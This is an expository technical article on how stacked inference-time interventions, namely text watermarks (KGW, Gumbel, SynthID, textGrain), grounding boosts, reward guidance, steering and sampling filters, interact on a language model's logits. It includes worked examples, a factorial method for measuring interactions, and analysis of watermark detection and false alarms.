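# Interference when several inference-time interventions act on the same logits

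## The interventions and where each one acts

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a sampling procedure uses these scores to pick the next token. Inference-time interventions change the output by altering part of this process as it runs, without retraining the model. Some hide a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets a detector later recognise the text as machine-written. Others keep the text faithful to a source document, steer it away from harmful content, or raise the rating it gets from a second model, called the reward model.

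A deployed system often applies several of these interventions to the same text. Its stack is the full set, in the order in which they act. They all influence the choice of the next token, so they can interfere with each other. For example, a bonus that a watermark adds to one word can make the system less likely to choose the word that the source document supports. How two interventions affect each other depends a good deal on where each one enters the process.

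### One step of decoding

*How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The weather today was cold and" as an example. The model turns each token of this text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Inside each layer, attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at the current one, in proportions that the model computes anew each time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a large matrix, which yields one logit l(k) for each token k in the vocabulary.

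The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(l(k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(l(j)/τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature τ scales the logits, and at τ = 1 it leaves them unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between them, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit introduces a factor that cancels.

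After softmax, a sampling filter may strike out unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampler rescales whatever remains so that it again sums to 1. Invented logits for four candidate words show the arithmetic:

| Next word | Logit | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 with top-k, k = 2 |
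|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 2.0 | 50.5% | 66.5% | 62.2% |
| grey | 1.5 | 30.6% | 24.5% | 37.8% |
| windy | 1.0 | 18.6% | 9.0% | 0 |
| sugary | −3.0 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 0 |

The last step is the draw. The sampler takes a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of the interval contains it. At τ = 1, a number up to 0.505 gives "overcast", one between 0.505 and 0.811 gives "grey", and so on. The model then runs again on the text with the chosen token added, so changing one token alters all the logits that come after it. This effect is called prefix drift below.

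How much room a step leaves for any of this depends on its entropy, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates:

H = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k)

H is about 1.04 for the four words at τ = 1, and would reach its maximum of 1.39 if all four were equally likely. H falls to 0.83 at τ = 0.5. H is close to zero after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia" because "Mathematica" is the only right continuation.

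The interventions act at different points along this path, and fewer of them edit the logits directly than the common term "logit adjustments" suggests.

| Point on the path | Intervention | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Activation steering | Vectors inside the model |
| Attention or logits | Grounding boost | Weight on the source text, or token scores |
| Logits | Token-level reward guidance | Token scores |
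| Logits | Green-list watermark (KGW) | Token scores |
| Allowed tokens | Top-k and top-p | Which candidates remain |
| The draw | Gumbel watermark, tournament sampling | The randomness behind the choice |
| Whole outputs | Best-of-n | Which finished text the user receives |

### Inside the model

Activation steering adds a vector v, scaled by a strength c, to the activations h at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + c·v. A common way to obtain v is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. The remaining layers process the shifted activations, which changes the logits.

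If a developer added v after all the layers and any normalisation, each token's logit would shift by c times a number that stays the same at every step. Steering usually happens many layers earlier, though, and the later layers transform the shift in a way that depends on the text so far, so v alone doesn't determine the resulting change in the logits.

A grounding boost, which favours tokens that the supplied source text supports, can also act at this depth. One kind raises the attention weights on the source's positions, so more of the source's content reaches the final vector. Other kinds act on the logits.

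### Edits to the logits

Context-aware decoding is the simplest grounding method to write down. The model runs twice at each step, once with the source text in its input and once without, and the sampler uses

l(k) = (1 + α)·l_with(k) − α·l_without(k)

where α sets the strength. Suppose a memo reports that an office has moved to Leeds, while the model remembers it as being in London. With the memo, "Leeds" has logit 4.0 and "London" 4.5; without it, 1.0 and 5.0. Ordinary decoding still prefers London. At α = 0.5 the combined scores are 5.5 for Leeds and 4.25 for London, and the memo wins.

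Two related methods also subtract a weaker prediction from a better one. DoLa needs no source text. It compares the final layer's prediction with an earlier layer's and favours tokens that gained probability in between, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges late in the network. It considers only tokens already fairly likely at the final layer, so it includes its own filter. DeCoRe makes its weaker prediction by switching off "retrieval heads", the parts of the attention mechanism that copy information from the context. It sets the strength of the contrast from the entropy of the prediction at each step, so the size of the edit varies from token to token.

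Reward-guided decoding at the token level adds w·r(k) to each score l(k), where r(k) is the reward model's rating of the text so far with token k appended and w is a weight. Rating tens of thousands of continuations at every step would take far too much computation, so practical versions rate only a handful of likely candidates.

The green-list watermark, often called KGW after the surnames of its first three inventors, edits the same scores for an unrelated reason. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) begins with a hard version, in which a hash of the previous token seeds a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the sampler never picks a red token. This leaves a strong trace but ruins some text, because the model cannot write "Barack Obama" if "Obama" lands on the red list after "Barack".

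The soft version, which is the one people use, adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones unchanged. The green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary. The bonus multiplies the odds of green against red by exp(δ), which is about 7.4 at δ = 2. If "grey" and "sugary" are green in the weather example, this bonus raises "grey" from 31% to 76% and "sugary" from only 0.3% to 0.8%, while "overcast" falls from 50% to 17%.

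The same bonus does almost nothing when one token dominates. If a red token has a probability of 99.9% and every alternative is green, the red token still has 99.3% at δ = 2. The soft watermark is therefore tolerable on names, sums and quotations, but these passages also carry little of it. Anthropic expects code to carry less watermark than most other text, because so much of it has to be exact. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, thinks most code has plenty of entropy, because programmers can vary the variable names, the spacing and how they solve each small problem. Both can be right, since many weak signals can add up over a long program.

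All of these methods add something to the same vector of scores, so the sizes of these additions can be compared on a common scale. The comparison should also account for temperature, because a bonus of 2 added before dividing by τ = 0.5 has the same effect as a bonus of 4 added afterward.

### Changes to the draw

A second family of watermarks replaces the random numbers used in sampling and does not change the logits. Aaronson devised the first, the Gumbel watermark, at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a number r(k) between 0 and 1 for each candidate token k. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The sampler picks the token with the largest r(k)^(1/p(k)), where p(k) is the token's probability.

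The exponent 1/p(k) ensures that each token is chosen with the right probability. The token with the largest r(k)^(1/p(k)) is the one with the smallest −ln r(k)/p(k). For a random r(k), that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p(k), and the chance that event k comes first is exactly p(k). Suppose the key gives "overcast" 0.30, "grey" 0.80, "windy" 0.50 and "sugary" 0.90. The scores are then roughly 0.09, 0.48, 0.02 and zero, so "grey" wins. "Sugary" has the highest r(k) but scores near zero because its probability is only 0.3%.

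A detector with the key recomputes r for each token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − r). Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Marked text averages more, because tokens with high r were more likely to be chosen. The "grey" in the example contributes 1.61.

Tournament sampling, the method in Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, instead picks each word through a small knockout competition. The sampler draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. In each round the key assigns every word a score, such as 0 or 1, and the higher-scoring word in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. Suppose the draw yields "grey", "overcast", "windy" and "overcast". If "grey" and "windy" score 1 in the first round and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" and "windy" meet in the final, where new scores decide the winner. The detector checks whether the words of a text have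 unusually high scores across the rounds. When one word is nearly certain, all the candidates are that same word, so it wins whatever its scores.

OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, does not fit neatly into either family. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) describe its rule in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. The vocabulary is divided into blocks, and the key generates a table of random-looking numbers with one row per block. At each step, the sampler uses one column and shifts probability towards the blocks with high numbers in it. Tokens within a block keep their relative probabilities. The sampler then draws the next token with ordinary randomness, whereas under the Gumbel watermark the key and the context determine that token. The shifts cancel out when averaged over the columns.

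textGrain introduces an explicit budget that limits the statistical dependence between the column and the chosen block to a set fraction of the step's entropy, so a nearly certain word is barely affected. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain is harder to detect than the Gumbel watermark after heavy editing. In their model, a share n^(−p) of a text's n tokens keeps the watermark, and the total probability of all tokens except the top one shrinks as n^(−q). The Gumbel watermark stays detectable in long texts as long as 2p + q is below 1, while textGrain with a table of fixed width needs p + q below 1/2. At p = 0.3, for example, q must be below 0.4 for the Gumbel watermark and below 0.2 for textGrain. They attribute the loss to the limited number of columns and give an example of another scheme with the same entropy budget that avoids it.

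### Choosing among finished texts

Best-of-n acts after sampling, so it doesn't change the logits or the draws at any step. The system generates n complete outputs, a reward model scores each one, and the user gets the output with the highest score. This can make some kinds of answer much more common. Suppose the model produces a certain kind of answer one time in ten. With n = 8 and independent outputs, 57% of batches will contain at least one answer of that kind, and if the reward model scores that kind highest, the user will see it about 57% of the time.

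This method is coarser than a token-level bonus. It can only choose among texts the model has generated, and any watermark is already in them.

### Detecting the green-list watermark

The KGW detector needs the hash function and its key. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. For each token of a text it works out the green list that the previous token would have produced, and it counts how many tokens are green. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green with a share γ of the tokens. The detector measures the excess in standard deviations:

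z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the length of the text. With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, the number of green tokens expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. A text with G = 130 therefore has z = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which should happen for about three in 100,000 unmarked texts. In a 200-token text, that takes 129 green tokens. Much of the later literature uses a looser threshold and reports the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of watermarked texts the detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. A 1% false alarm rate corresponds to z ≈ 2.33, or 117 green tokens.

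The calculation assumes that whether one token is green is independent of the others, which is false for repeated text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name fifty times adds fifty green tokens to the count because of one chance assignment. Counting each distinct pair of adjacent tokens only once in both G and T corrects this.

How large G will be depends on the probabilities that the bonus meets. Kirchenbauer and colleagues make this exact with a quantity they name spike entropy, Σₖ p(k)/(1 + c·p(k)), which is low when one token dominates and approaches 1 when many tokens share the probability. The constant c depends on γ and δ. Their theorem gives the expected number of green tokens as at least

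γ·exp(δ)·T·S / (1 + (exp(δ) − 1)·γ)

where S is the average spike entropy of the text. They tested it on about 500 texts of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The average S was 0.807, for which the formula guarantees 142 green tokens; the texts averaged 159.5. The detector caught 98.4% of them at z = 4. Among the three quarters with the highest spike entropy it caught every one, so the misses came from the predictable texts.

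The formula uses the probabilities that the watermark receives, after steering, grounding or any other upstream intervention has acted on them. An intervention that makes the next-token distribution more concentrated lowers S, and therefore the expected number of green tokens. The detector cannot correct for this because it has no access to the logits.

### Why stacks are now ordinary

Temperature and top-p have long been standard settings. Watermarking is newer, and European law is a major reason for its adoption. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a form that machines can recognise. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. The code is voluntary and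 describes one way to comply. Information Age names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to the rules, which exempt very short text.

Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes that Google has marked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, and Aaronson describes the scheme as running in all Gemini text models. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text that changes only the source of the randomness. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark by region.

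Coverage has grown since then. By November 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed the company's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mark is also present, with a few gaps, when customers use the supported models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October 2026, set out a narrower, phased plan. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU would get the textGrain watermark over the following weeks, and programmers anywhere could switch it on for select models. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics,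 as the entropy argument would predict.

Much commercial text now passes through at least a temperature, perhaps a filter, and a watermark. Large providers publish little about their decoding settings, so it is hard to know from outside how much more they add at this stage. Anthropic does disclose one conflict, warning that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the watermark when a customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. It gives no reason and no failure rates. Lower temperatures and tighter filters do leave less randomness for a watermark to use, but the warning also covers higher temperatures, which should help. An engineering limitation in how that model handles custom settings would explain the warning at least as well. The other models on the list carry no such warning.

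## How stacked adjustments combine

A watermark bonus, a grounding boost and a reward term can all reach the same logits in the same step. If each of them adds a fixed amount to each token, the combined result is easy to write down. Let p₀(v) be the probability of token v without any intervention, and let bᵢ(v) be the bonus that intervention i adds to its logit. After softmax,

p(v) ∝ p₀(v)·exp(Σᵢ bᵢ(v))

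The sign ∝ means "proportional to", before the values are rescaled to sum to 1. Fixed bonuses are added together, so their order doesn't matter, and a system gets the same probabilities whether it adds the watermark before or after the grounding boost.

### Scores add, probabilities do not

Adding to a token's logit multiplies its probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) derives this for a method that shifts one model's logits by α times the difference between two other models' logits. This multiplies the first model's probability by (q/p)^α, where q and p are the probabilities from the other two. Statisticians call such a combination a product of experts. One tiny factor is enough to rule a token out. A ban is equivalent to a bonus of minus infinity, which no finite bonus can offset, so a fixed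 list of banned tokens also gives the same result whether it is applied before or after fixed bonuses.

The watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the logit of each green token. Suppose only four tokens are possible, A, B, C and D, with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. B and D are green, so the watermark adds δ = 2 to each of their logits. The source document supports A, so a grounding boost adds 1.5 to A's logit.

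| Condition | A | B | C | D | Green share | Log-odds of green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 3.2% | 0.269 | −1.00 |
| Watermark | 23.7% | 64.4% | 3.2% | 8.7% | 0.731 | +1.00 |
| Grounding | 89.0% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.083 | −2.40 |
| Both | 58.2% | 35.3% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 0.401 | −0.40 |

Applied separately, the watermark raises the green share by 0.462 and grounding lowers it by 0.186. If these effects added, the stack's green share would be 0.269 + 0.462 − 0.186 = 0.545, but it is 0.401. Token C starts with a probability of 8.7%. The watermark alone lowers this by 5.5 percentage points and grounding alone by 6.0, so adding the effects would give C a negative probability.

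The last column gives the log-odds, the logarithm of the green share divided by the red share, and on this scale the effects add. The watermark raises the log-odds by exactly 2 with or without grounding, and grounding lowers them by 1.40 with or without the watermark. The gap arises because a shift of 2 in log-odds changes a probability much more when it crosses one half than when it stays near 0 or 1.

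The effects of adjustments on log-odds add exactly for any two single tokens, but may not add for groups of tokens. For example, the watermark leaves the log-odds of "A or B" against "C or D" at 2.00 without grounding, but lowers them from 3.27 to 2.66 with grounding. Additivity for the green group depends on the watermark treating all green tokens alike and all red tokens alike.

### When the order matters

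The formula applies only when the bonuses do not depend on the current scores. Many steps in a real stack don't meet this condition, and temperature is the most familiar example. With the same settings and a temperature of 0.5, the green share is 0.88 if the watermark comes first, because temperature then doubles its bonus, and 0.50 if temperature comes first.

Sampling filters also depend on the scores, so whether they come before or after the watermark affects which tokens can be sampled. With top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, filtering the original probabilities keeps A, B and C. The watermark then raises the probability of B, the only green token left, to about 0.71. If the watermark comes first, the filter keeps B, A and D, and the green tokens have a total probability of about 0.76.

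The order of two filters can also change the result. Top-k with k = 2 keeps A and B and rescales them to 73% and 27%. A top-p filter at 0.7 then keeps only A. In the reverse order, A has only 64%, so top-p also keeps B to reach 70%, and top-k then keeps both. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to find when a model gets stuck repeating itself, which happens when the filter leaves only the token that continues the loop. With top-p at 0.9, that token ordinarily needs a probability of 0.9. If a temperature of 0.7 is applied first, 0.823 is always enough, because the required odds fall from 9 to 9^0.7, or about 4.66.

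How much order matters in practice depends on how far the settings are from normal. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, counted the tokens that survive each filter. When temperature was applied before top-p, raising it from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens that top-p kept from 2 to about 90,000. The four-token example shows the same effect on a small scale. At temperature 2, A, B and C together reach only 89.8%, so top-p also keeps D.

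They then reversed the usual order on four models, choosing the candidate tokens at temperature 1 and applying the higher temperature only among them. With this order, quality held up to temperature 3 for three filters, including min-p, which keeps tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. A judge model scored their output 4.1 to 4.6 out of 10, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 under the usual order. The change only partly helped top-p, because top-p already admits many unlikely tokens at uncertain steps.

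The difference is small at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, ran both orders on seven open models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The order changed accuracy on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions by at most 4 points, and some of that could be noise because each test had only 50 questions. Neither study included a watermark, so they show how much order can affect text quality but not how much it can affect watermark detection.

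Some interventions compute their bonus from the current logits. *Adaptive Text Watermark for Large Language Models* (2024) multiplies the logits of selected tokens by 1 + δ instead of adding δ. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the grounding boost of 1.5 goes to B, which is green. Applying the boost before the watermark gives B a logit of (1 + 1.5) × 1.5 = 3.75, while applying it afterward gives 1 × 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.0. The multiplication also lowers D's logit from −1 to −1.5 instead of raising it, because that logit is negative.

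A watermark that switches off at predictable steps can be much more sensitive to the order of adjustments. Suppose it adds its usual bonus of 2 only when the entropy is above 0.6. The four tokens have an entropy of 0.95 at first, and 0.44 after the grounding boost on A. If the watermark is applied first, it adds the bonus, and the final green share is 0.40. If grounding is applied first, the watermark adds nothing, and the green share is 0.08. The developer might prefer the second result, since grounding has made the exact word matter at this step. But a detector would find almost no watermark in a text full of such steps.

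The effect of activation steering on the logits also depends on the text. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) notes that steering interventions that work well alone may interact when combined, so their joint effect is hard to predict.

One way to avoid choosing an order is to solve for all the preferences together. In *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026) treat each decoding step as finding the distribution q that maximises the expected logit minus a weighted sum of penalties. If the only penalty is for low entropy, the solution is ordinary softmax, and fixed bonuses become part of the logits.

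Other preferences depend on q itself. Ji and colleagues, for example, reward a token for being likely to appear at least once in K draws. The gain from a small increase in q is then proportional to K(1 − q)^(K−1). With K = 4, this factor is 2.9 for a token at 10% and 0.5 for one at 50%, so any other intervention that makes the token more likely reduces the gain from raising q further. The contributions still add up in the equation that the best q must satisfy, but each one depends on the final q, so the decoder usually has to approximate the solution iteratively. Solving for all the preferences jointly makes their order irrelevant, but they still affect one another.

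### Measuring an interaction

To find out whether two interventions interact, an experimenter needs four conditions: neither, each one alone, and both. The interaction is

I = E(AB) − E(A) − E(B) + E(none)

A and B are any two interventions, and E is the average outcome in each condition, such as factual accuracy or the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the interaction I is zero, the effects add. An experiment that compares only "watermark" with "watermark plus grounding" can show how grounding affects watermarked text, but not whether grounding would have the same effect without the watermark.

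This is the standard two-by-two factorial design, which R. A. Fisher and Frank Yates developed for agricultural trials. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces its history in medicine. In the well-known ISIS-2 trial, doctors gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks a clot-dissolving drug, aspirin, both or neither. The benefits appeared to be roughly additive. Fisher thought experimenters usually have no grounds for assuming additivity in advance, and he wanted them to test for it.

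Yates's definition of the interaction includes a factor of one half that some other definitions omit, so published values are not always comparable. With the factor, the interaction has the same standard error as the average effect of a single intervention. Without it, the standard error is twice as large, and detecting an interaction takes about four times as many samples as detecting an average effect of the same size. A small experiment that finds "no significant interaction" may have had too few samples to detect one.

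Whether the adjustments interact also depends on the scale. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, point out that no interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. In the four-token example, the interaction is 0 in the log-odds of green and −0.14 in the green share. It is +0.10 for the probability of A, because grounding raises A by 25 points alone and by 35 points under the watermark, where A starts lower and can rise further. An experimenter should therefore choose the outcome that matters to users and state its scale before looking at the results.

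Some interactions survive any change of scale. The genetics paper *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the clearest case, in which a factor raises the outcome in one setting and lowers it in another. Stretching the scale cannot remove this interaction because it cannot turn a fall into a rise. Temperature has this kind of effect on the green share. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share from 0.27 to 0.12 in unmarked text, but raises it from 0.73 to 0.88 if a watermark has already been applied.

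Testing larger stacks requires more conditions. Three interventions that are each on or off have eight combinations, and five have 32. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) used this kind of design to study prompts, with three factors at three levels each, for 27 conditions. Its "three-way interaction" is the actual result minus the baseline and the three separate effects. This measure is a useful warning that something in the combination has gone wrong, but it mixes interactions between pairs with any effect that occurs only when all three factors are combined. Separating them also requires the results for each pair.

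### Cancellation, amplification and side effects

Cancellation occurs when one intervention undoes some of what another achieves. In the example, increasing the boost to A from 1.5 to about 2.1 would bring the green share of the watermarked step back down to 0.27. This is partly due to chance, because A happens to be red under this key. With another key, A might have been green, and grounding and the watermark would both have raised A's logit.

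Averaging over all six ways to make two of the four tokens green removes the effect of which tokens a particular key makes green. The average green share without a watermark is then 0.50, with or without grounding. The watermark raises it to 0.81 in the ungrounded step but only to 0.67 in the grounded one, so the interaction is again about −0.14. This interaction remains because grounding concentrates so much probability on A that the watermark has less room to change the choice. If every step looked like this one and had a fresh green list, the detector's expected z would reach 4 after 41 tokens without grounding and after 134 with it.

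Amplification is the opposite of cancellation, and a watermark combined with temperature can produce either. At temperature 1, the watermark raises the green share by 0.46. At temperature 0.5, it raises the share by 0.76, from 0.12 to 0.88, if the watermark's bonus is added before temperature is applied. If temperature is applied first, the rise is only 0.38, which is cancellation. A developer who calls the two interventions "compatible" therefore needs to specify their order.

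Two interventions can also damage a property that neither is meant to affect. Suppose C is the first word of a safety warning. Together, the watermark and the grounding boost cut the probability of C from 8.7% to 1.8%, because probabilities sum to 1 and raising those of other tokens lowers that of C. The interaction formula does not reveal this harm. It gives +0.05 for C, since the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses. To detect such a side effect, an experimenter has to measure the third property directly, both with the full stack and with no intervention.

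### Prefix drift

These calculations cover a single step. Each chosen token changes the later logits, so even if the effects of two interventions add exactly at one step, their joint effect on a whole text can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, split the change in a token's score under a watermark into two parts. One is the amount that the watermark adds at the current step. The other is prefix drift, the difference between the model's score for the token after the watermarked text so far and its score after the text it would otherwise have written:

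change = bₜ(v) + [zₜ(v | marked prefix) − zₜ(v | unmarked prefix)]

Suppose a source document gives the date of a meeting as May 12. The watermark first leads the model to write "session" instead of "meeting", which is harmless in itself. But after "session", the model relies a little less on the document, so "May 12" gets a lower score even before the watermark acts on the date. The watermark then pushes "May 21" ahead. This kind of drift has also been measured, as a loss of attention to the source.

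Very small changes to the scores can make two runs diverge. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports a test with no intervention, in which the model always chose the top-scoring token. The two runs differed only in whether the model processed a prompt alone or in a batch of 32, which slightly changes the rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. On all three prompts tested, the runs chose a different token within 4 to 14 steps, and by the end 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed. With 32-bit arithmetic, none of the three diverged. The sample is tiny and the prompts were not randomly selected, but a watermark changes the scores far more than rounding does. If an intervention has a 1% chance of changing the token at each step, about 63% of texts will have diverged within 100 tokens.

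Most changed tokens probably make little difference to the meaning. A few matter a lot, and *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) calls these forking tokens. In one of its examples, a small Llama model solving a word problem puts a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then leaves the host of the party out of its count. When the experimenters weaken the model's general bias toward common tokens, it writes "invited" instead of the comma, counts the host and gets the right answer. The paper presents three such cases as illustrations and does not test how much the single token contributed.

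Drift also affects the other interventions in the stack. The green list in KGW depends on the previous token, so changing that token changes the list for the next step. A grounding method or reward model scores text that the watermark has already altered. An experimenter can isolate the effect at one step by feeding the model the same fixed text in all four conditions and comparing the logits at each position. Letting the model generate its own text in each condition gives the total effect, and the difference between the two results is due to drift.

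Divergence alone is not evidence of harm, however, because two ordinary samples from the same model and prompt also soon diverge. Harm shows up in averages over many prompts and random seeds, so E in the interaction formula has to be an average.

### Earlier evidence from changes to model weights

An earlier experiment on stacked interventions changed the models' weights but not their decoding. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change. Knowledge editing replaces individual facts, compression removes weights or stores them less precisely, and unlearning tries to erase hazardous knowledge. The researchers applied each pair in both orders, mainly to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

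The paper uses two metrics: order-free error, which is 1 minus the score of the better order (a perfect score is 1), and order sensitivity, which is the absolute difference between the two orders' scores. The paper's text defines order-free error using the maximum of the two scores, but its printed formula uses the minimum, which would measure the worse order. The results match the text. One combination of editing and unlearning has an order sensitivity of 1.0 and an order-free error of zero, which is possible only if one order scored 1, the other scored 0, and the metric used the higher score.

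Order often mattered, but no single order was best. It was generally better to prune, which sets some weights to zero, before editing. Of two methods that store weights in fewer bits, it was better to apply GPTQ after editing and AWQ before it. At 4 bits, order sensitivity for the success of edits made by ordinary fine-tuning was 0.36 with GPTQ and 0.04 with AWQ. Unlearning generally worked better before compression.

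A general test of ability could hide the problem. For the editor MEMIT combined with the pruning method Wanda, order sensitivity was 0.24 on edit success but nearly zero on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Similarly, a decoding stack's fluency score could stay steady while the watermark weakens or the text becomes less accurate.

Neither metric measures an interaction in the four-condition sense, because neither subtracts the methods' separate effects. A pair may have a high order-free error because one method fails by itself. The findings on order also cannot be applied directly to logits, because a weight edit happens once, before generation, while a decoding stack acts at every token and its result feeds into the next step.

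Later changes can partly reverse earlier ones. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from a small Qwen model, then erased two unrelated concepts. The first erasure raised the model's loss on the Eiffel fact from 0.05 to 8.91; a higher loss means the model finds the fact less likely. The loss then fell to 5.21 after the second erasure and 4.85 after the third, so part of the fact had come back. A developer who tested only after the first erasure would have missed this.

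Interventions may interfere with each other even if they act at different points. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) tested the rule that defences applied at different stages (before, during or after training) don't conflict, using defences for image and other classifiers. The rule's balanced accuracy was 40% on eight combinations with known results and 36% on 30 new ones. Guessing would score 50%, because balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the combinations that work and those that fail.

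They did much better, at 90% and 86%, by checking whether a later defence overrides the changes an earlier one made, or removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on. Some model watermarks, for example, depend on hidden triggers that a later defence is designed to suppress. Both problems also occur in decoding. A top-p filter can delete a green token that a watermark has promoted, and a grounding boost can remove the uncertainty that a watermark needs, even though it acts at a different point in the stack.

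## What a watermark guarantees and what each guarantee depends on

A watermark can come with three guarantees: the detector wrongly flags no more than a set share of unmarked texts, it catches most marked ones, and the watermark leaves the distribution of the model's outputs unchanged. These guarantees depend on different conditions, so another intervention in the stack can break one without breaking the other two. For instance, a strong grounding boost can make a watermark nearly undetectable without adding false alarms.

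### False alarms

The guarantee on false alarms is the most robust, because it depends on the key and hardly at all on the model. He, Shang and colleagues (2025) set out the standard argument in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*. The detector computes a score from each token and the key's random numbers for that position. If the writer chose the token without using the key, this score has a known distribution, regardless of how likely the token was. Statisticians call such a score pivotal. Under the Gumbel watermark, for example, the token's number r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

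Interventions that don't use the watermark key change which words appear in unmarked text but not how the detector scores them. Suppose a developer switches the watermark off and turns up a grounding boost until the model writes "Leeds" 99% of the time. The key assigns "Leeds" a number r without regard to the model, the memo or the boost, so r is still as likely to be low as high, and the word's score of −ln(1 − r) still averages 1. The same reasoning applies to steering, reward guidance, sampling filters and best-of-n, provided that none of them uses the key.

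*Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (Huang, Tian and Narayanan, 2026) requires a good scheme to keep false alarms within the limit for every possible distribution of unmarked text. In practice, false-alarm rates are close to what the theory predicts. He et al. ran eight statistical tests for the Gumbel watermark on human writing and found false-alarm rates between 0.4% and 1.5%.

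The false-positive guarantee is an average over possible keys, but a provider may use one key for a long time. For example, companies might paste the same legal notice under millions of emails. With a 1% threshold, about one key in a hundred would flag the notice, and a provider using one of those keys would flag every copy.

Repetition inside a text, as in the earlier "Barack Obama" example, is a more common problem. If an unmarked 200-token text consists of one 40-token passage repeated five times, and a green-list detector with γ = 0.5 counts every token, the average green count is still 100, but the standard deviation rises from 7 to 16. The threshold of 117 green tokens, which should flag 1% of unmarked texts, flags about 13% of such texts. The stricter threshold of 129 flags about 4%, instead of three in 100,000. Counting each distinct pair of tokens only once avoids this.

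Key-blind interventions can therefore cause false alarms indirectly, by making a model repeat itself, as low temperatures and tight filters do. Some detectors are more prone to these false alarms than others. He et al. found that tests comparing the whole distribution of scores with the expected one do well on watermarked text at low temperature, partly because repetition distorts that distribution. But repetition would also distort it in unmarked text. They measured false-alarm rates on human writing, which is rarely so repetitive, so those rates are little evidence of how often the tests would flag an unmarked model that repeats itself.

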